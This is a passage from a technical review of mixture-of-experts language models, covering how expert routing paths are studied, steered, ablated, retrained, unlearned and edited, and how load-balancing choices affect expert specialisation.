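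Ye and colleagues also found that a token's language, identity and position were easier to predict from the unreadable part, especially in the middle layers. They infer that routing in those layers largely bypasses surface features. But the unreadable part has at least 15 times as many dimensions as the readable part, so it should hold more of almost any feature. Repeating the probes on random subspaces with as many dimensions as the readable part would show whether routing bypasses surface features in particular.

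Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, found that the experts selected for a token across all layers of gpt-oss-20b are usually enough to identify the token. Their record includes all four selected experts per layer instead of only the top one. It also covers the first and last layers, where Ye and colleagues likewise find more surface information in the readable part.

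### Colons and clusters across languages

Ye and colleagues plotted the paths of 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B to show that paths depend on a token's function. Some colons introduced a type in Python code (as in "a: int"), some introduced a list or an explanation, and some separated hours from minutes. The three uses followed visibly different paths. However, the surrounding text also differed, since a colon in a time follows a digit and a type annotation appears in code. Comparing colons with different functions within the same kind of code would be a stricter test.

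In the larger study, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b. They defined a token's path as its top expert in each of layers 8 to 16, and grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese term for blood lipids. A third contained brand names, including Adidas, McDonald's and the Chinese name of Lenovo. Gu and colleagues independently found paths for punctuation, people's names, time expressions and verbs such as "said".

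These groups are far more coherent than the mixed inputs of single experts, but they are also far smaller. A single expert with an even share would be the top choice for about 310,000 of the 10 million tokens in the sample. Nine layers of 32 experts allow $32^9$ paths, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, which is 3.5 million for every token. If the top experts were random and independent, only one or two pairs of tokens would share a path. Tokens that do share one have very probably had similar hidden states through all nine layers, so their coherence is unsurprising. To show that paths are better units than experts, and not just smaller ones, researchers would have to compare them with equally small groups formed in some other way, such as each token's nearest neighbours.

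Small groups also leave many tokens ungrouped. Gu and colleagues recorded the top experts of 7.18 million tokens through all 24 layers of their ordinary model and found 6.26 million different paths. At least 5.3 million of these paths must have contained only one token, so about three quarters or more of the tokens had no others on their path to be compared with. Shorter paths would each cover more text, but two layers of 32 experts allow only 1,024 paths, so the tokens on each would be more mixed. Ye and colleagues do not report how many of their tokens shared a path with another.

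Another drawback of paths is their number. There are fewer experts to describe than autoencoder features, but any large sample could contain millions of paths.

Ye and colleagues did make one comparison between groups formed in similar ways. In each of the nine layers, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters, separately by the readable part, the unreadable part and the full hidden state. They grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in every layer, then took 100 groups of each kind and examined ten tokens from each.

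| Basis of the groups | Rated interpretable | Distinct tokens among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Readable part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Full hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |
| Unreadable part | at least 95% | 1.1 |

Nearly all the groups were interpretable, whichever part of the hidden state produced them. Groups from the unreadable part mostly repeated a single token, while those from the readable part were more abstract, bringing together different tokens with related meanings. The abstract calls the clusters from the readable part substantially more monosemantic than those from the full hidden state, but a cluster that repeats one word in one sense is also monosemantic, so monosemanticity doesn't measure this abstraction.

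That property is useful if it comes from the router, but it might instead come from reducing 2,880 dimensions to 32, which discards detail no matter which dimensions are kept. Random subspaces of the same size would again be the right control, because their groups might be just as varied but less coherent. Another limitation is that the ratings are for these artificial clusters, while the evidence for actual expert paths consists of selected examples.

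### Forcing tokens onto a path

Tokens could share a path because their hidden states are alike, even if the path has little effect on the model's output. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested for such an effect by changing the routing of Qwen3-30B-A3B. To build a path for a concept, they ran several of its words through the model and found the expert that most often ranked first in each layer. During generation, they added a constant, usually 8, to the scores of these target experts in layers 16 to 31. This added the target to the selected experts in each of those layers, while the router still chose the other seven. As a control, they gave the same boost to one random expert per layer.

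The first test used the colon from a Python type annotation, with a boost in layers 8 to 39. Forcing the colon onto the path for clock times raised the share of digits in the following text from 0.087 to 0.792, while the random path lowered it to 0.018. Instead of types such as "int", the model wrote strings such as "188108824081". The path greatly changed the form of the text, but the examples are not clock times, so it did not carry the full meaning of a time.

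A path for religion had a different result. Athmaram and colleagues built it from Chinese words and measured English ones, so repetition of the original tokens could not explain an increase. Across 60 neutral openings such as "Let me tell you about", religion words were 7.1 times as probable as with the random path, and a held-out list of words was 12.4 times as probable, but the generated text hardly changed. A path for money made money words 3.6 times as probable as with the random path, but money words still made up only about 1 per cent of the text.

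Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats persist because they reinforce themselves. Once the model has written a digit, more digits become likely. Steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits from 0.085 to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60, so brief steering has a lasting effect.

A simpler explanation for the contrast is that the push towards religion was weak in absolute terms. The total probability of religion words rose from 0.12 to 0.83 per cent per token, so a 20-token continuation would contain a religion word only about 15 per cent of the time. In a separate test, the clock-time path gave time-related tokens a probability of 46 per cent. The 0.12 per cent also appears to be the level under the random path, since the ratio between the two religion figures is close to 7. In another experiment, the unsteered level was 0.29 per cent, which would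 make the increase over ordinary routing nearer threefold.

Athmaram and colleagues could not reliably steer most of the nine concepts they tried. Steering had strong effects for religion and money, and a weak effect for law that disappeared on held-out words. It had no reliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. The path for nature made nature words less likely and multiplied the odds of religion words by about five. Neither how rare a concept's words were nor how distinct they were in the model's hidden states explained which concepts worked.

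The effects came mainly from the middle layers, but this does not show that the sequence matters. Each target expert might contribute a small effect independently, in which case the path would be a list of useful experts rather than a unit with its own meaning. One could test this by forcing the first half of a path, the second half, and both. If the change in log-odds from forcing both halves equalled the sum of the changes from forcing each one alone, combining them would have no additional effect.

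### Separating an expert's identity from its gate weight

Boosting the target expert's score also reduces the contribution of every other selected expert, because Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the selected experts' gate weights to add up to one. In the four-expert layer from the beginning, experts 1 and 4 ran with rescaled weights of 0.62 and 0.38, and expert 3 had a score of −1. Adding 2.6 to that score would be enough to select expert 3 in place of expert 4, with a weight of 0.40. Adding 8 would also select experts 1 and 3, but with weights of 0.007 and 0.993.

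In the real model, the top expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, but the boost raised the target's weight to about 0.96. A forced path therefore nearly replaces eight experts with one in every steered layer. The extra weight matters, because raising the boost from 6 to 8 increased the probability of time-related tokens from 0.139 to 0.457, even though a boost of 6 already made the target the top expert in every steered layer.

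Athmaram and colleagues tested in two ways whether the expert's identity mattered as well. They first made the router include the religion expert at several gate weights, then did the same with a random expert. As the weight increased, the probability of religion words rose from 0.0025 to 0.014 with the religion expert, but never exceeded its ordinary level of 0.0029 with the random one. They also compared the religion experts with others that run equally often or produce outputs of similar size. The religion path still made religion words 3.7 times as likely as the frequency-matched experts did, and 6.6 times as likely as the size-matched ones did. The expert's identity therefore determines which words become more likely, with the size of the increase set by the gate weight.

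The evidence is weaker at weights that occur naturally. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion experts raised the probability to 3.45 times its ordinary level (95 per cent interval 1.44 to 9.82), but the increase was not statistically significant on the held-back words. Rescaling had also raised the actual weight to 0.55, above that of a typical top expert. At a nominal weight of 0.125, an equal share for each of the eight experts, the effect disappeared. These tests show what a path can do when forced, but they don't measure how much the model relies on it in ordinary use. Removing single experts from naturally chosen paths gave no clear answer to that question.

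### Results in other architectures

Athmaram and colleagues repeated the religion test in three other models. They also checked how many of six concepts had their own path.

| Model | Experts run / available | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, relative to random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 / 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 / 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
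| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

In the paper's table, steering worked better in Qwen1.5-MoE, where only half the concepts had separate paths, than in OLMoE, where all of them did. This does not support the paper's conclusion that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path.

Some of the variation comes from how each model weights its experts. OLMoE does not rescale the selected weights to add up to one, so the boost raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98 and made the whole layer's output unusually large. The clock-time path then had no effect on the share of digits. When Athmaram and colleagues restored the usual total, the path raised the share from 0.043 to 0.281, although only 4 of 40 continuations began with a valid time. The religion path remained ineffective, with religion words slightly less likely than in the unsteered model.

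## Removing, retraining and editing experts in ordinary models

Forcing tokens through an expert shows what the expert can do at a high gate weight. To learn what a model needs the expert for, researchers have to remove or change it, then test the model on the task in question and on others. These tests can have three results that are easy to confuse. The model may do worse without the expert. It may do worse without it on only one task. Or changing the expert may affect only one task, which is what an engineer correcting a fault wants.

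### Before and after in an invented model

The table gives accuracies for an invented model in which expert C was chosen at random.

| | Chemistry | Law | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Expert A removed | 38 | 41 | 36 |
| Expert B removed | 40 | 69 | 70 |
| Expert B retrained to forget chemistry | 40 | 52 | 69 |
| Expert C removed | 69 | 70 | 69 |
| Expert C retrained to forget chemistry | 41 | 69 | 70 |

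Removing expert A hurts performance in every subject, but a researcher who tested only chemistry would mistake it for a chemistry expert. Removing expert B hurts only chemistry, yet retraining it also lowers the law score by 18 points. This can happen if B receives some legal tokens but normally adds little to them. Removing B then takes away only a small contribution, while retraining may replace it with a large, harmful one.

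Suppose a model can do chemistry without one of its experts, but retraining that expert suppresses chemistry and leaves the model's other abilities intact. The edit succeeds, but it does not prove that the expert stored the chemistry knowledge. To distinguish this case from one where the expert did store it, a study needs to retrain random experts for comparison and test the model on unrelated tasks.

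### Experts that matter for everything

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced DeepSeek's combination of many small routed experts with shared ones, reports an early removal test. The researchers disabled growing proportions of the top-ranked routed experts and measured the error in predicting text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. They compared the results with those of an older design that had the same error when all experts were available. The error rose faster in DeepSeekMoE, and they concluded that its experts were harder to replace.

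This is evidence against redundancy, but an average over the whole Pile cannot show whether the missing experts served particular subjects, because removing experts like A or experts like B would raise that average. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* notes that developers monitor specialisation mainly to avoid wasting capacity on duplicate experts. The test suits that purpose.

The clearest real examples of expert A come from Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They looked for experts in the early layers whose outputs contained extremely large entries. An expert's largest entry had to be in the top 0.5 per cent of all experts and above a tenth of the model's maximum. Three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B qualified, as did ten in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then skipped these experts whenever the router selected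 them. As controls, they skipped equal numbers of random experts, drawn either from the whole model or from the same layers.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Super experts skipped | Random experts in the same layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, easy science questions | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, exam questions (MMLU) | 78% | 56% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% | 42% | 90% |
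| Qwen3-30B-A3B in reasoning mode, MATH-500 | 88% | 1% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 98% | 4% | 98% |

The length of the answer may explain the pattern of damage better than the subject. The results for easy science and school mathematics alone might suggest that these were mathematics experts, and Su and colleagues single out mathematical reasoning as especially affected. But in reasoning mode the Qwen model's score on a programming test also fell, from 44 per cent to zero. On nearly every MATH-500 problem that Su and colleagues reviewed, the damaged model repeated itself until it reached the maximum length. This failure does less harm on multiple-choice tests.

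The router gives the super experts very high scores for the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. The experts add a few enormous numbers to that token's hidden state, which persist through nearly all the later layers. Attention layers then direct much of every other token's attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Skipping the three Qwen experts reduced this attention by about 90 per cent. The same experts met the criteria on web text, mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions, and both before and after the model's final stages of training.

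The choice of test can also hide damage. Without its super experts, DeepSeek-R1 could solve almost no problems, yet its perplexity on encyclopedia text rose only from 3.3 to 5.2. In the earlier pruning test on gpt-oss-20b, the harm also showed mainly when the text included answers. A check for side effects should therefore include text that the model writes itself.

### Strengthening and weakening domain experts

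Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, tried to identify experts for particular domains and to measure their causal influence. They studied Mixtral 8x7B and smaller models from DeepSeek and Qwen on three tasks: recognising emotions in television dialogue, answering MMLU questions and solving school mathematics problems. For expert $i$ and domain $D$, their score is

$$S_i(D) = \big(1 - H_i(D)\big)\,A_i(D), \qquad H_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[-p_i(x)\log p_i(x)\big]$$

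where $A_i(D)$ is how often the expert runs in the domain and $p_i(x)$ is its gate weight among the selected experts. They intend a high score to mean that the expert runs often and with certainty in that domain.

The formula does not compare an expert's use across domains. If $H_i$ is the same for both, an expert that runs on 90 per cent of tokens in every domain outscores one that runs on 40 per cent of mathematics tokens and on nothing else. The experts that Wang, Xu and colleagues found near the top for almost every exam subject could therefore count as domain experts in all of them. The certainty term can also treat a much smaller gate weight as the more certain choice. With natural logarithms, a weight of 0.05 gives an $H$ of 0.15, which the formula treats as more certain than the $H$ of 0.37 given by a weight of 0.37.

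Hu and colleagues identified what they call driver experts by disturbing the router's scores by a fixed amount and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. They then multiplied the router's scores for the chosen experts by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8. In the DeepSeek model, strengthening the domain experts raised accuracy in mathematics from 84.6 to 86.8 per cent, and weakening them lowered it to 81.3. Weakening the driver experts lowered it to 75.8. However, multiplying a score by 1.2 strengthens an expert only if the score is positive. A score of −1 becomes −1.2, which makes the expert less likely to run.

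The published figures also need checking. In mathematics, strengthening the domain experts gave the same accuracy as strengthening the driver experts, to four decimal places, in all three models. Weakening the two groups gave different accuracies, so the match is probably not due to the groups containing the same experts. The unmodified Mixtral is listed at 80 per cent on a benchmark where Su and colleagues measured 57, although differences in prompting might explain some of the gap.

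Hu and colleagues did not compare the chosen experts with random ones, and they reported results only for the domain they had used to select the experts. At most, their results show that these experts matter for the tasks. The results do not distinguish a mathematics expert from one that the model uses for everything.

### Retraining only the experts that a task uses

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, changed the experts' weights and also tested other abilities. They ran a sample of each task's training data through DeepSeek-V2-Lite and ranked the experts in each layer by average gate weight or by how often the router selected them. They then trained only the top-ranked experts, taking enough to cover 10 per cent of the total gate weight or 20 per cent of the selections. This was between 2 and 15 of the 66 experts in a layer, depending on the task. The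 router stayed frozen but could still send any token to any expert.

Samples from different tasks shared almost none of their top six experts in a layer, while samples from the same task shared nearly all six. Wang, Xu and colleagues had found heavy overlap between exam subjects in the same family of model. The tasks here were less alike than the exam subjects, ranging from Cherokee translation to summaries of customer service calls. But the rankings also covered whole texts, which supports the earlier suspicion that relying on the last token made the exam subjects look too similar.

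The table gives average scores after training, for the target tasks and for seven tests of general ability. Experts in the second row were ranked by how often the router selected them.

| Parts trained | Parameters trained | Target tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 | 62.4 |
| Most relevant routed experts | 1.4B | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Random routed experts, same number | 1.4B | 46.6 | not reported |
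| Shared experts only | 0.45B | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| Shared experts, attention, routers and embeddings | 1.3B | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Whole model | 15.7B | 51.0 | 58.8 |

Training the relevant experts achieved most of the gain from training the whole model and lowered general ability by less than a point. But training random experts produced about four fifths of the same gain. More than half of the difference between the two came from one task, translation from Cherokee, where training random experts gave a score 13.5 points lower. On legal judgments, it gave a slightly higher score. The choice of experts seems to matter a great deal for some tasks and little for others.

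The table lacks the figure that would show whether choosing relevant experts protects other abilities. Training only the shared experts preserved general ability almost as well as training the relevant routed experts, so the side effects may be small mainly because training changed few parameters. Full training also used three times the learning rate, which could explain part of the difference. However, at nearly equal size, training the shared parts (1.3 billion parameters) lowered general ability by 2.4 points, while training the relevant experts (1.4 billion) lowered it by 0.9. This suggests that routed experts are safer to change, although the comparison covers a single model and the difference is small.

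### Unlearning and the experts that take over

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. It usually minimises

$$\ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_f$ contains the unwanted material and $D_r$ contains unrelated text. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, applied four existing methods to two mixture-of-experts models and two dense ones, with the aim of removing hazardous knowledge. Most of the mixture-of-experts models lost far more general ability than the dense ones did.

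Zhuang and colleagues traced the problem to the router. As unlearning progressed, the model sent the unwanted material to different experts. The forget loss fell partly because the experts that had originally processed the material no longer received it. Training also damaged the replacement experts, which had other functions. They call this fake unlearning because the original experts may still contain the knowledge.

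Freezing the router did not prevent the shift, because retraining earlier layers changes the hidden states the router receives. In the four-expert layer from the beginning, the token at (2, 1) went to experts 1 and 4. If retraining an earlier layer moved it to (1, 2), its scores would be 1, 2, 1 and 1.5, and the same router would send it to experts 2 and 4. Expert 1 would be unchanged but would no longer process the token. When Zhuang and colleagues trained only the experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, its MMLU accuracy still fell from 60 to 32 per cent.

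Their remedy starts by finding the single expert with the highest average gate weight on the unwanted material. They train only this expert and its router, and add a penalty for the layer:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}} = \|g - a\|^2$$

Here $g$ is the vector of gate weights, and $a$ has a 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for all others. The penalty keeps the router sending tokens to that expert during unlearning. The table gives results for one unlearning method, RMU, which disrupts the model's hidden states for the unwanted material. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on the hazardous-knowledge test.

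| Parts trained | Qwen1.5-MoE: hazardous knowledge | MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: hazardous knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| Standard method | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| Chosen expert | 25.4% | 53.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| Random expert | 35.1% | 59.5% | 27.2% | 51.8% |

Confining the change to one expert clearly reduced the side effects. The choice of expert mattered in the Qwen model, where training a random one left much of the hazardous knowledge in place. In the DeepSeek model, training a random expert removed slightly more of this knowledge than training the chosen one, but lowered the MMLU score by a further 2.4 points. On a second benchmark, which tests the removal of real-world facts, training a random expert cut accuracy by half in Qwen and by nearly four fifths in DeepSeek, though training the chosen expert cut it further in both.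 These random experts at least partly resemble expert C in the invented table.

Another experiment weakens the case that the knowledge was in one expert. Zhuang and colleagues took the top expert from each of several layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and compared them at the same level of forgetting. MMLU accuracy was between 54.4 and 54.9 per cent for the five experts with the highest gate weights among those reported, and 42.6 and 23.6 per cent for the two with the lowest. So at least five layers were almost equally good places to suppress the same facts. The anchor penalty also changes the routing, so the finished model may depend on the chosen expert more than the original did.

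Attempts to recover the facts with 400 specially optimised prompts failed, which is some evidence that the change was more than superficial. But Zhuang and colleagues measured side effects by average accuracy on MMLU, which could hide a large loss in one area. Someone removing knowledge of dangerous viruses would want separate scores for ordinary virology and medicine, where damage is most likely.

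A specialised expert can even be harder to protect, because the retain loss directly affects an expert's weights only through tokens that reach it. If an expert receives 400 of every 1,000 unwanted tokens but only 20 of every 1,000 tokens from text the model should retain, it gets 20 times as many training signals to forget as to preserve its other functions. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) identifies this mismatch and gives retained tokens more weight, so that both kinds of text reach the selected experts at comparable rates.

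*GRIP* (2026) proposes measuring the rerouting itself, as the Jaccard overlap between the experts selected for retained text before and after unlearning. Given the frozen-router result, researchers have to compute this overlap using the changed model's hidden states, since the old ones would not reflect the shift. Even a perfect overlap would not show that the experts still process those tokens in the same way, because unlearning has changed some of their weights.

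### Editing a single fact

Fact editing makes a smaller change, such as replacing an outdated officeholder with the current one. *MoEEdit* (2026) describes the common approach. The editor disturbs hidden states to find the layer that most influences the answer, but this does not identify an expert within the layer. The editor then calculates a layer output that would produce the new answer and adjusts the weights to give this output while preserving other associations.

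In a mixture-of-experts layer, several experts can share the adjustment. Let $h_i$ be the neuron activity of expert $i$ for the fact, and $\Delta W_i$ the change to the expert's output matrix. If the routing stays the same, shifting the layer's output by $\delta$ requires

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal T} g_i\,\Delta W_i\,h_i = \delta$$

Many combinations of changes satisfy this equation. One expert could produce the whole shift, or all the selected experts could each produce part of it. *MoEEdit* works through the experts one at a time, so a successful edit does not show which of them originally held the fact. Each expert's change is also multiplied by its gate weight. An expert with a gate weight of 0.3 would have to change its own output by 1 to shift the layer's output by 0.3. If another token activated the same neurons equally but the expert's gate weight for that token was 0.6, the layer's output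 for it would shift by 0.6 unless the method protected it.

For that protection, *MoEEdit* restricts each update to directions that preserved knowledge does not use. If the columns of $K_i$ are the neuron activities of expert $i$ on text to preserve, and the projection $P_i$ satisfies $P_iK_i = 0$, then

$$(W_i + \Delta W_i P_i)K_i = W_iK_i$$

Suppose an expert has two neurons, and the preserved text activates them as (1, 0) and the new fact as (1, 1). The projection keeps only the second entry, so the edit can change the answer for the fact without affecting the expert's output for the preserved text.

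The equation covers only the activities in $K_i$ and their combinations, which exclude those of tokens that the router normally sends to other experts. If an edit in an earlier layer reroutes such tokens to this expert, the equation guarantees nothing about how the altered weights will process them. This is one reason that *MoEEdit* is designed to keep routing stable as well as make accurate edits. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) describes *MoEEdit* as the only earlier method developed specifically for mixture-of-experts models. A thorough test of such edits would compare the damage to tokens that reached the edited expert all along with the damage to tokens that reach it only after the edit.

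## How training choices and model size change specialisation

The effect of an edit can depend on the model. Unlearning with a randomly chosen expert removed most of the hazardous knowledge from DeepSeek-V2-Lite but left much of it in Qwen1.5-MoE. The two models differ in training data, number of experts and other respects, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. Studies that train several models and change one setting at a time give better evidence. So far, the amount of text the load-balancing loss covers has shown the clearest effect.

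### Balancing within a few documents or across a batch

Developers split each training batch into micro-batches and send them to different processors. A micro-batch often holds only a few sequences of text, usually from one source. Common training software computes the load-balancing loss separately in each micro-batch and averages the results. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, compared this with computing the loss over the whole batch. For $M$ micro-batches and $N$ experts, the two losses are

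$$\mathcal L_{\text{micro}} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^m P_i^m, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{global}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i\,\bar P_i$$

where $f_i^m$ and $P_i^m$ are expert $i$'s fraction of the tokens and its average probability within micro-batch $m$, and the bars denote averages over the batch.

Suppose a batch contains one document of program code and one of legal text, each in its own micro-batch. The layer has four experts and runs two per token. It sends all the code tokens to experts 1 and 2 and all the legal tokens to experts 3 and 4. For each token, the two selected experts have a probability of 0.45 each and the other two have 0.05 each.

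| Text covered by the loss | Fractions for experts 1–4 | Average probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code document | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Law document | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 | 3.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 each | 0.25 each | 2.0 |

The micro-batch loss is 3.6, as high as if the layer had collapsed onto two experts, and it pushes code tokens towards the law experts. The whole-batch loss is 2, its value for an even load, and it does not discourage this division of tokens between experts.

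Dividing experts by kind of token can satisfy both losses. The shares of prepositions and punctuation are similar across most documents, so a router can send each kind to its own experts and still balance every micro-batch. Qiu and colleagues suggest that micro-batch balancing partly explains why earlier studies found experts for kinds of token but not for subjects.

They trained models of three sizes with each type of balancing.

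| Model, total / active parameters | Sequences covered by the loss | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 4 → 512 | 8.17 → 8.04 | 41.6% → 43.5% |
| 15B / 2.5B | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 60.0% → 60.8% |
| 43B / 6.6B | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 55.0% → 57.3% |

The balancing method also affected routing. With micro-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15 per cent of the code or mathematics tokens, and most experts received similar shares of English literature. With whole-batch balancing, many experts received over 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens. The analysis appears to use the smallest model, where an even share would be about 6 per cent. Chinese law, Chinese literature and Chinese instructions shared many of their busiest experts, and these hardly overlapped with the busiest experts for code.

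Computing the loss over the whole batch improved performance because the text was more varied, not because more tokens gave a more precise estimate of the load. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the load from a small random sample of tokens from the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038). Weakening the micro-batch loss to an eighth of its usual weight helped little, lowering perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159.

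These controls measured performance, so the evidence about specialisation comes mainly from comparing routing under the two losses. This evidence covers only routing specialisation, because Qiu and colleagues did not test whether the experts' effects differed more, or whether removing a mathematics expert from the model would harm only its performance on mathematics.

### Exceptions to the pattern

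Some experts in *OLMoE-1B-7B* strongly prefer particular sources, even though the model used micro-batch balancing. In *EMO*, Wang and colleagues list micro-batch balancing as one difference between OLMoE-1B-7B and the ordinary model they trained for comparison. The comparison model therefore seems to have used wider balancing, yet its routing followed kinds of word more than subjects. Whole-batch balancing removes an obstacle to dividing by subject, but other aspects of training must affect whether experts divide that way.

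The balancing loss for OLMoE-1B-7B covered only one micro-batch at a time, which also strengthens the argument by Lasy and colleagues that balancing over small batches leads each expert to handle unrelated subjects. The model's large training batches had seemed to be evidence against that argument.

Narrow balancing is a greater problem for training methods designed to keep each document within a small pool of experts. In *EMO*, combining the two made training unstable. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* suggests that narrow balancing may also weaken the division between experts because the direction shared by the hidden states changes from one small batch to the next, so the router cannot learn a consistent set of directions to ignore.

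### A test with eight languages

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, measured the effect of balancing against a division that they knew in advance. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each model had one mixture-of-experts layer that ran 4 of 32 experts per token, so every language could have four experts of its own. Their score for specialisation is routing purity:

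$$\text{purity} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_d \frac{n_{i,d}}{n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $n_{i,d}$ is the number of those from language $d$. An expert with 700 Thai tokens out of 1,000 has a purity of 0.7, while one that receives equal numbers of tokens from all eight languages has a purity of 0.125.

With text in eight languages, sending every token to its language's experts gave worse predictions than learned routing, because digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight. Fixing the assignment only for the half of the tokens that most clearly belonged to one language, and letting the router place the rest, gave better predictions than any learned router tested.

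Across 98 combinations of settings, the number of sequences covered by the balancing mattered most. When balancing covered a single sequence, weakening it raised purity but left more experts underused. Balancing across more sequences allowed both high purity and even use. Some training systems limit how many tokens an expert may process and skip the excess. Models trained with stricter limits reached a lower maximum purity.

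This test is easier than dividing English text by subject, because a Thai word identifies its language without any context. A router that followed only token identity could therefore score highly. The link between specialisation and performance may also be weaker in ordinary text. On the eight languages, a combined score for purity and even use of experts had a rank correlation of −0.80 with prediction error. When Falke and colleagues trained models with the same settings on a general mixture of text, that score's correlation with the new models' error was only −0.28.

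Falke and colleagues also trained larger models, with 9.6 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of general text. Balancing the load across 64 sequences instead of 4 improved predictions most on specialised text such as mathematics, although the load was equally even in both cases. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' results. Greater specialisation is a likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because Falke and colleagues did not measure purity in these models.

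### Balancing without a penalty

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that a strong balancing loss can conflict with the task because its gradients change the router. Adjustable corrections avoid those gradients. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) describes this approach as giving experts "maximum freedom to specialize".

The results from Qiu and colleagues do not support such a strong claim. When the corrections responded to the load on only 4 sequences, perplexity was 8.52, worse than the 8.17 with a penalty over the same amount of text. With 512 sequences, perplexity was 8.08 with the corrections and 8.04 with the penalty. Corrections based on the load from a few documents still send related tokens to different experts. Falke and colleagues likewise found only small differences between four balancing methods when each covered enough text.

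Corrections also need tuning. In the comparison by Ahrac and colleagues, corrections spread the load much more evenly than a balancing loss did. But *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that at one fixed step size, the load became far less even as the number of experts grew. A method that balances 64 experts well may therefore leave some experts in a larger layer with too little training to specialise usefully.

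Comparing finished models is less informative because they can differ in several ways at once. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* found that the router suppressed the hidden states' shared direction in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, but found no sign of this in Trinity Mini, which was trained with corrections. The two models also used different optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights, and hidden states grew more alike with depth only in gpt-oss-20b.

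### Smaller experts and shared experts

A layer can divide its work more finely without becoming larger. *DeepSeekMoE* proposes splitting each expert into several smaller ones and running proportionally more of them. A layer that runs 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the layer runs 8 of 64 and has about 4.4 billion combinations, with the same number of total and active parameters. The design also sets aside a shared expert for knowledge that is useful for every token.

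The researchers trained several models on the same 100 billion tokens and compared their prediction errors on the Pile.

| Model | How it selects experts | Parameters, total / active | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | 0.2B / 0.2B | 2.060 |
| Hash Layer | Fixed function, one expert | 2.0B / 0.2B | 1.932 |
| Switch Transformer | Learned router, one expert | 2.0B / 0.2B | 1.881 |
| GShard | Learned router, two experts | 2.0B / 0.3B | 1.867 |
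| DeepSeekMoE | Learned router, 7 small experts of 63, plus one shared | 2.0B / 0.3B | 1.808 |

Adding a shared expert to GShard improved most of its benchmark results, and splitting each expert into two and then four smaller ones improved them further. However, better performance may not mean that the experts are more specialised. The Hash Layer model did not learn how to assign tokens, but still achieved about 70 per cent of Switch Transformer's improvement over the dense model. Much of the benefit of having experts therefore does not depend on learning how to divide tokens among them, or on the division being one that people would recognise.

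Falke and colleagues tested smaller experts more directly by further splitting the experts in their language models. The models that predicted best had purer experts and spread the load less evenly among them. Strict balancing may therefore become less useful as experts become smaller.

Even accurate labels for all 63 routed experts would omit the shared expert, on which every token depends. When the DeepSeekMoE researchers disabled the shared expert and ran one more routed expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which is worse than the small dense model's loss. Part of this increase may have occurred because the rest of the model had always trained with the shared expert present. Training with two or four shared experts instead of one made almost no difference to the loss.

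### Starting from copies of a dense layer

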